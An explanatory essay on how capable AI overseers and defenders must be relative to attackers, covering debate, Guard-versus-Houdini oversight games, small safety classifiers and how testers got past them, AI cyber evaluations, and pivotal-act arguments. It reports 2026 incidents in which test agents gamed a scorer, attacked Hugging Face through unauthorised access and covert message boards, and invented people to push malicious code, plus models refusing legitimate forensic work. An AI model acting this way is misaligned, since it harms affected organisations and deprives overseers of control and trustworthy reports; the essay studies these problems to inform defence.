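The difference in difficulty between factoring a number and checking its factors grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in less than a thousandth of a second, and its owner doesn't need to know how they found it.

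Some claims are much harder to prove than others. A completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but proving that a puzzle has no solution usually takes a longer argument. Unfortunately for the defender, safety is often the harder kind of claim. One infected animal could prove that the five people's product is dangerous, but to show that it is harmless, they would have to rule out every way it might do harm.

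### Questioning a stronger party

In the 1980s computer scientists discovered that a weak checker can verify many more claims if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She shows him a ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. He can always tell whether she swapped them if the colours differ, but if they are the same, he has to guess and will be right half the time. A liar's chance of answering correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If her friend does so, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

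*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person questioning a single AI model. The person accepts a claim only because it has passed a series of checks. If each check has at most a one-in-five chance of passing a false claim, a false claim will pass five checks at most once in 3,125 attempts. The one-in-five limit has to hold whatever the model has said earlier in the conversation, because its answers can steer the person towards certain questions.

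Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 that a second AI could do some of the questioning. In AI debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose one model says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to a million, the other disagrees, and the judge has no time to add up the list. The judge asks the first model for the totals of the two halves and checks that these add up to a million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half-total must be wrong too, and the second model points to it. The judge then asks the first model to split that half. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

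For a list of about a million numbers, this would take 20 rounds. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only a modest amount of computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

The judge in the example is weak, but the second model has to be strong enough to find the false total. Real arguments don't always divide as neatly as a sum. A dishonest debater may present an argument with hundreds of steps, and its opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two theoretical responses. In "doubly-efficient" debate,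 an honest debater needs only modest computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. A later design, prover-estimator debate, aims to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments.

### Gatekeepers and detectives

These methods only work on someone who has to answer. A gatekeeper can withhold something the other party wants until the answers are satisfactory. If the friend with the coloured balls refuses to play, for example, the colour-blind woman doesn't accept his claim. A detective has no such leverage over people who would rather not be found, and learns nothing if a stranger in a crowd stays silent.

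A DNA supplier can have an AI system look for gaps or contradictions in the five people's explanation of their order, and refuse the order if any remain. The supplier can do this even if the five have a better AI adviser, because the burden of proof is on the customer. If the five make the DNA themselves, the police have to work from whatever fragments of evidence they find, and nothing offsets the adviser's skill at making what the five are doing look innocent.

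Bengio's argument for a guardrail at least as smart as the agent it watches is therefore stronger for a detective than for a gatekeeper. A detective who is less smart than the suspect can miss what a clue means, but a gatekeeper can still say no when they don't understand an explanation.

A government can give some of the gatekeeper's advantage to its detectives by requiring licences. If nobody may own a DNA synthesizer without a permit, an inspector who finds one in the rented laboratory only has to check whether the five have a permit, not work out what they were making. But every honest laboratory also has to apply for a permit, and the rule doesn't cover methods that need no licensed equipment.

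Gatekeepers also have trouble when settling a dispute requires facts that nobody knows. The debate about the list of numbers ended with a number the judge could look up, but a debate about an altered virus might depend on how easily the virus spreads between people, which the judge can't look up and shouldn't test.

### Contests between unequal models

Experiments give some idea of how much more capable a system can be than its overseer before oversight fails. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model and found that it could outperform that model. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 was not trying to deceive anyone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested overseers that had to judge an opponent instead of training a stronger model.

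They called the overseer the Guard and the model trying to defeat it the Houdini. They measured the general capability of 14 language models by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The models then played four games against each other in both roles, and each received separate ratings for its play as Guard and as Houdini. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

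1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

General capability improves skill more in some games than in others. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a secret killer among them by talking and voting. More capable models played both roles better, but capability helped the villagers more than the killer.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard judged the debate. More capable judges chose the right answer more often on most sets of questions. More capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge.

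In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to add a hidden fault to a short computer program without failing the program's tests, and the Guard had to say whether the program contained one. Here the Houdini gained more from capability, because more capable models produced more faults that worked. A working fault from a more capable model was no more likely to fool the Guard than one from a less capable model.

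The last game, Wargames, was a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard played the company's monitor, and another model narrated the story and decided whether the escape succeeded. More capable monitors won more often, but more capable escaping systems did not.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a Guard would win if its general rating was 400 points below the Houdini's. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play would almost never win the other games.

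The researchers had to extrapolate these results because the ratings of their 14 models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. They also told the models to be deceptive, and a model that is deceptive for its own reasons may behave differently. Still, the estimates give little reason to expect that a much weaker overseer will usually win.

A chain of overseers might do better. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks an even stronger one. Each gap is smaller, but the whole chain fails if any link does. The table applies the researchers' formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that capability helps both sides equally. When a Guard and a Houdini are equally capable, the Guard wins half the time in the even game and 10 times out of 11 in the other.

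| Links in the chain | Success in an even game | Success in a game that favours the Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

In an even game, a chain lowers the Guard's chances. In a game that favours the Guard, two links are slightly better than one, but adding more reduces the gain. Chains are more useful when the gap is very large and the game strongly favours the Guard. In some of the researchers' calculations, a chain turned odds of about 20 to 1 against the Guard into 20 to 1 in its favour. Their estimates for the four games already assume the best number of links, so a longer chain would not improve them. The formula treats the links as independent, although a mistake at one link could make mistakes at later ones more likely.

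The choice of game therefore matters as well as the capability gap. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the Guard has the easier task at equal capability and gains more than the Houdini from extra capability. A gatekeeper can often do this because it sets the conditions for entry, whereas a detective mostly has to play the game the attacker has chosen.

### What a good critic adds

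In earlier experiments, debate helped judges who could not see the evidence, because the debaters quoted it to them, but it helped little or not at all when judges could already see everything. Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that explains when debate works. In their debates, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, they ran a version called consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution and nobody criticised it.

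The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts. The researchers scored the verdicts from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
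| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The judge with the greatest disadvantage, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only one problem in eight but still benefited from the debate. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the proposed program would fail.

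Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism gave most of the benefit with less work.

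The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also chose problems whose answers a computer can check, which isn't possible for most questions about what a laboratory is for. If the explanation is right, a defender could use a fairly weak judge as long as it also had a strong critic it could trust. This would change the parity claim but not refute it, because somebody on the defender's side would still have to be good at finding the flaw.

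Debate has had little use outside research. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight in production.

### Small classifiers that guard large models

AI companies use small models to screen large ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which sorts conversations into harmful and harmless to stop people from getting help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers, the programs that do the sorting, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the main model.

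Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation needed for the screening by doing it in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals of the large model (here Claude Sonnet 4.5), checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

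The probe adds very little computation because the large model already produces those internal signals. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Yet in tests on recorded attacks, the probe alone was almost as good as the classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either alone.

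The table compares four versions of the system. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole conversations | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
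| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic first reported that the earlier design added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the main model. If that figure is right, the latest design adds a little under 1 per cent. It refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. That is half the false-positive rate that would swamp the police with harmless suspects if cameras watched everyone, but a false alarm here means that a customer loses one answer, not that an officer visits them.

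The evidence that the latest version is also harder to defeat is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness. With a single case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, which includes the rate for the earlier design. Experts outside the main testing programme found general ways past the version with two classifiers, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

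The classifiers show that a small model can guard a larger one when it only has to recognise dangerous help, not provide it. They also have the advantage that every answer passes through them, so they can block it before the user reads it. But in these tests, a person was trying to misuse the large model, and the model itself was not trying to evade the classifiers. Developers report that stronger models sometimes evade their monitors. The five people in the rented laboratory may also never encounter a classifier if they use a downloaded model.

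## Evidence from computer security

AI systems already attack and defend real computer networks, so computer security offers the best evidence so far on how capable a defender has to be. Some of the field's strongest defences are older than today's AI and work without anyone having to anticipate or judge the attacker.

### Guarantees from mathematics

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. An attacker that tried 10^18 keys a second would need

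3.4 × 10^38 / 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds

to try them all. That is about 10^13 years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. An attacker a million times faster would still need about ten million years, and the defender could cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the key, which costs almost nothing.

Intelligence would help an attacker if it led to a shortcut for breaking a cipher. Nobody has proved that the common ciphers lack one, and cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to break them have failed. A large quantum computer would provide a partial shortcut, which longer keys can offset. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a random key as long as the message reveals only its length, however clever the attacker is, provided the key is kept secret and used only once. But somebody has to deliver that key safely. Attackers usually steal the key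 or trick its owner instead of attacking the cipher, and the mathematics doesn't protect against that.

Programmers can get a similar guarantee for software through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the kernel, or central part, of an operating system. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the memory reserved for it. An attacker can't find such a flaw by searching harder, because the kernel has none. Cohen's theorem that no program can recognise every virus doesn't prevent such a proof, since the developers only had to prove something about one program, which they wrote with the proof in mind. They needed about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code, so most software has no such proof.

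The original proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and manufacturers pack the rows of cells closely together. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that a program could change bits in one row by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. They found the problem, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, researchers at Google used it to take control of a computer.

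Rowhammer attacks the memory a program runs in, so checking every line of a verified program would not have revealed the problem. Supporters of the superiority claim worry about this kind of surprise. Manufacturers responded with broad measures, such as refreshing the memory's charges more often, but researchers later got past several of them. A verified program can therefore still be attacked, but only through the proof's assumptions or the specification.

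### Searching for flaws first

The security of unverified software depends largely on who finds its flaws first. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, using contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

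A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs whatever it finds before the attacker can use it. If the two searches are independent, the attacker ends up with a given flaw with probability p(1 − p), because it has to find the flaw and the defender has to miss it. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

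1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

When neither side searches much for flaws, the attacker finds few. As both sides search more, the attacker benefits until the defender starts to run out of flaws to repair.

The defender's thoroughness matters more here than its lead over the attacker, and a defender that searches well enough doesn't need a lead. If the defender finds 99 per cent of the flaws, an attacker that finds all of them still has a usable flaw only 9.6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than one that also finds 99 per cent.

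This result depends on there being few flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, a defender that found 99 per cent would leave about ten for the attacker, and companies add new flaws whenever they write new code. The result also depends on the two sides searching independently. Suppose that flaws vary in difficulty, and that each side finds every flaw up to its own level of skill. A defender as skilled as the attacker then leaves it no flaws to find, but a less skilled one misses the hardest flaws however long it searches, so the parity claim would be right about software.

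### What AI defenders have found

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested AI systems on this search in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that found and repaired flaws in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. The organisers planted the flaws, so they knew how many there were. Seven of the 42 semifinalists reached the final in August 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA gave them 54 million lines of code and four hours of cloud computing time each. At the rate of the seL4 proof, verifying that much code would take over 120,000 person-years.

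Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and repaired 43 (61 per cent), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Elsewhere DARPA gives these rates as 86 and 68 per cent, which would fit a total of 63 flaws, and compares them with 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the maintainers of one program had independently found and fixed one of these. The systems produced repairs for 11 unplanted flaws, all in Java programs.

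DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, such as a confirmed flaw or a working repair. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which implies about 2,400 successful tasks. Tasks presumably outnumber the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, because several teams found the same flaws and counted each discovery and repair separately. Dividing total spending by 72 gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw, still far less than the largest bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

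DARPA later offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for work on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

These results are impressive but don't yet put defenders on the safe side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. If an attacker finds 77 per cent of the flaws and the defender repairs 61 per cent, then in the simplified model with ten flaws, the attacker has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that remains unrepaired. The contest also had no attackers, so it measured only the defenders' search, and its planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

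Repairs also have to reach the people who use the software. The systems took 45 minutes on average to repair a flaw. Hospitals and other health-care organizations take an average of 491 days to patch one, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. An attacker who learned of a flaw on the first day could exploit it for about 16 months, even if the defender had found it first. More intelligent software would do little to shorten the delay when a hospital can't switch off its machines to update them.

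### Whether the defender needs the best model

If weaker AI models find the same flaws as stronger ones, defenders can protect their software without the best model. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. British government security teams used AI to search many collections of code for weaknesses. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that many frontier models (the most capable available) and near-frontier models did about equally well, as long as the teams broke the work into narrow, well-designed tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried several leading models on its own cloud systems. All of them found weaknesses worth patching, and their strengths differed.

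The models' different strengths suggest that their discoveries are at least partly independent. If so, a defender might do better by running several good models than by waiting for one outstanding model. But even if every model finds something worth fixing, the best one may also find flaws that the others never would, and an attacker needs only one such flaw. To settle the question, someone would have to take software that a much stronger model had already searched and count the flaws that the weaker models missed.

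AI companies can also let defenders search for flaws before attackers do. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too powerful for general release. In April 2026 it announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a security programme that lets selected organizations use the model to look for flaws in important software before attackers have anything similar. They can use this temporary lead over most attackers to make repairs that last after it ends. A company outside the programme benefits only if it uses the repaired software and installs the updates.

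### Attacks on an empty network

Tests of AI attackers have mostly left out the defender. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

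AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. With so few attempts, the rise from the earlier version's three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time. AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before, and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

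Money can partly make up for skill in these tests. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that describes the two simulations, reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation the models used, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore produced roughly the same gain. An attacker with a second-best model and a large budget might get further than one with the best model and a small budget.

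AISI's network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. They also began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI's tests still lacked these defences.

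Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over 32 steps, so alarms might have stopped many of these attacks. But attackers would presumably try harder to avoid detection if alarms had consequences, and nobody knows how much that would slow them down.

### Who noticed the attacks of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of security problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

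Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It was using a language model to sort through its security records and detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company made this public on 16 July and said the detection had come earlier that week, so several days had passed since the attack began. Meanwhile, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

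Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Each failure gave the defender another chance to notice something, as one would expect from Bejtlich's argument about intruders. But the failures also made the attack harder to understand. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones."

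To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI had not released, so the defender was probably using the weaker model. This counts against the parity claim for noticing and reconstructing an attack. The outcome also depended on which models the defender was allowed to use, and for what.

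Hugging Face had more trouble judging what the agents had left behind. Scraps of code from the test looked the same as rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to SANS, a security training organization, the company therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The rebuild was expensive, but it worked without anyone having to tell the two kinds of code apart.

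OpenAI should have been in a better position, since the agents were its own and it could read their reasoning, but it did not learn that they were responsible until about a week after the attack ended. Around late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board, but the people on duty decided the test could continue. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

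The tool worked in June, but people misjudged what it found. A more capable monitor might have explained the danger better, but a rule that stopped any test whose agents went online without permission would probably have served OpenAI as well. The company also missed some of the activity when it looked back. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* says that outside investigators identified more than ten previously undisclosed websites where agents had exchanged messages during a test that barred them from posting online.

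The investigation by METR and Redwood also exposed a weakness in using AI as a judge. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, as much text as 10,000 novels. They had AI systems do much of the reading, using $400,000 in computing credits. Some of these systems adopted the attackers' point of view. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials too mildly, and a second suggested that even this description might be overstated, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", a reference to the message board where the agents had planned the attack.

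A second check is worth much less if both analysts make the same mistake. These analysts had the suspects' recorded reasoning, but no suspect was trying to mislead them in person. A more intelligent analyst might have resisted that reasoning, but so might a simpler program that only listed which credentials each agent had used and whether it had permission to use them.

OpenAI took even longer to learn of another case. Agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health-insurance programme, in June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

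AISI contained its own incident much faster. In late July it ran a security test 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. But the misconduct had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live.

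In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, whose approval the code needed, refused it and could do so without knowing who had written it or why. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can also approach one project after another until a maintainer makes a mistake.

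| Who noticed | What gave the agents away | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A language model sorting security records | Several days after the attack began |
| OpenAI, in the same attack | An internal monitoring alert | About a week after the attack ended |
| AISI | General network monitoring | Up to three days after the misconduct began |
| An open-source maintainer | Human review of proposed code | Before the code entered the project |

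The company with the most capable AI was the slowest in the table, and a person reading proposed code was the quickest. Speed depended on whether someone was looking in the right place and had the authority to stop what they saw. But this record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face put most of their effort into deceiving the test's scorer. An attacker that worked mainly to stay hidden might not appear in the record.

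### From networks to pathogens

Hugging Face missed the start of an attack and recovered by rebuilding its servers. A defender against the five people in the rented laboratory would not have several days to notice a release, and could not reverse the deaths it caused. The incidents therefore support the claim that a modest defender can notice a capable attacker, but they don't show that it would notice early enough when the attacker's first success does irreversible harm.

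Hugging Face also owned the servers it was watching and had a record of what happened on them. No defender has anything like this for the world's laboratories, homes and warehouses. The five people may leave as many traces as an intruder in a network, but the traces would be scattered among suppliers, landlords and electricity companies, most of whom don't share their records.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is hard to transfer for another reason. A programmer who finds a flaw can remove it, but a biologist who discovers a way to make a dangerous virus cannot change the human body so that the virus no longer works. Suppose the defender can fix only a fraction f of what it finds. In the simplified model, the attacker has a given weapon with probability p(1 − fp). If f is one half, this probability keeps rising as both sides search harder, so extra investment never begins to favour the defender.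 When both sides find everything, the attacker still has five of the ten weapons on average.

Greater capability may not solve this problem either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good AI system for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker system. Some fields may also have a ceiling on performance. As attackers approach it, the defender has little or no advantage in skill, and the outcome depends on whether the technology makes it easier to cause harm or to prevent it.

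## Stopping an attack, and the argument over pivotal acts

A defender that can't remove a weakness has to stop the people or machines that would exploit it. This often takes little skill, as when police seal an attacker's rented laboratory. Their job gets harder if the warning they receive is vague, if the laboratory is abroad, or if there are hundreds of laboratories to seal on the same day.

A defender that can undo its mistakes can act on weaker evidence, and needs less skill at judging it. Suppose only one alarm in ten is correct. If police close a laboratory for a week after every alarm, they will close nine honest laboratories for each plot they stop. Most governments would probably accept that if the plot could kill millions, but burning down nine honest laboratories would be much harder to accept.

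But a defender who stops attackers one by one has to succeed every time, and the number of possible attackers grows as the technology spreads. Some writers on AI safety conclude that only a pivotal act would be enough.

### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that a pivotal act requires a dangerously powerful AI system. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people can. He first argues that AGI would spread quickly, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer. If every large developer held back, this would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

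Some invented figures show why the number of developers matters. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. Halving each developer's risk reduces this to 23 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would still be 92 per cent. Each developer's annual risk would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent to bring the ten-year figure to 5 per cent.

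A developer can't solve the problem by building only a weak, safe system. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. Somebody therefore has to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI. His usual example of such a pivotal act is burning every GPU in the world. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed.

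Yudkowsky then argues that people can't do anything on this scale without AI, because their opponents don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. People would need an AI system to find a method they couldn't find themselves. In a 2021 written conversation with Ngo about how hard it is to make AI safe, he said that if the task didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now.

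Finally, a system able to burn all the GPUs would not be safe merely because it was weak. Yudkowsky compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its designers have given it the right properties and its operators maintain them. Its makers also could not learn by trial and error, because people would notice the first failed attempt. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts".

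| Step in the argument | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|
| Other developers will soon be able to destroy the world | How fast the technology spreads |
| Somebody has to stop all of them | Force or authority |
| People can't do this without a very capable AI system | Intelligence, used in place of authority |
| A system that capable is dangerous | Intelligence |

The third step is the weakest. Governments already know how to close chip factories and disconnect data centres. They lack an agreement to do it, and a cleverer plan would help only if it worked without one. A reader's comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch's reply to such proposals, describes this as a trade-off between technical ability and political power. An unlimited amount of either would be enough, but any realistic plan requires some of both, and a shortage of one increases the need for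 the other.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to a defender with little authority. He thinks that describes every defender we are likely to get. He told Ngo that no sufficiently powerful act lies within the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously consider. This is a forecast about what governments will agree to, and it could be wrong even if he is right about the danger of powerful AI.

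Even his pivotal act does not require an AI system that is better than every attacker at everything. He wanted the least dangerous task that would suffice, and preferred a system that could engineer microscopic machines to one that could write AI code or model human psychology in detail. But he doubts that developers can separate abilities this way. In his example, nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. Some abilities do stay separate, as chess engines show, but tracking down chips all over the world is much less self-contained than chess.

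Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to using the phrase for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay might still help a defender by giving it time to install sensors, pass laws or make its own AI safer.

### The harm in planning one

Critch accepts much of this argument. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will eventually build an unsafe AGI if the world allows it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer with a safe AGI should use it to shut down other projects by force, whether by hacking their computers, destroying their hardware or threatening them.

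Critch argues that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act causes harm. The developer would have to hire people willing to attack other companies, and they would struggle to work with outsiders or trust one another. If they gained control of a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before their competitors could stop them. Competitors would hear of the plan from former employees and, fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, would rush to finish first and take less care over safety. A defender that planned a pivotal act could therefore make an attack more likely.

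Groups may still have a strong incentive to plan a pivotal act. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects that if many groups control self-improving AGIs, they will face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace. Herd thinks the first groups to control an AGI will foresee this and probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if it is risky. If Critch is right about fear, their rivals will expect the attempt.

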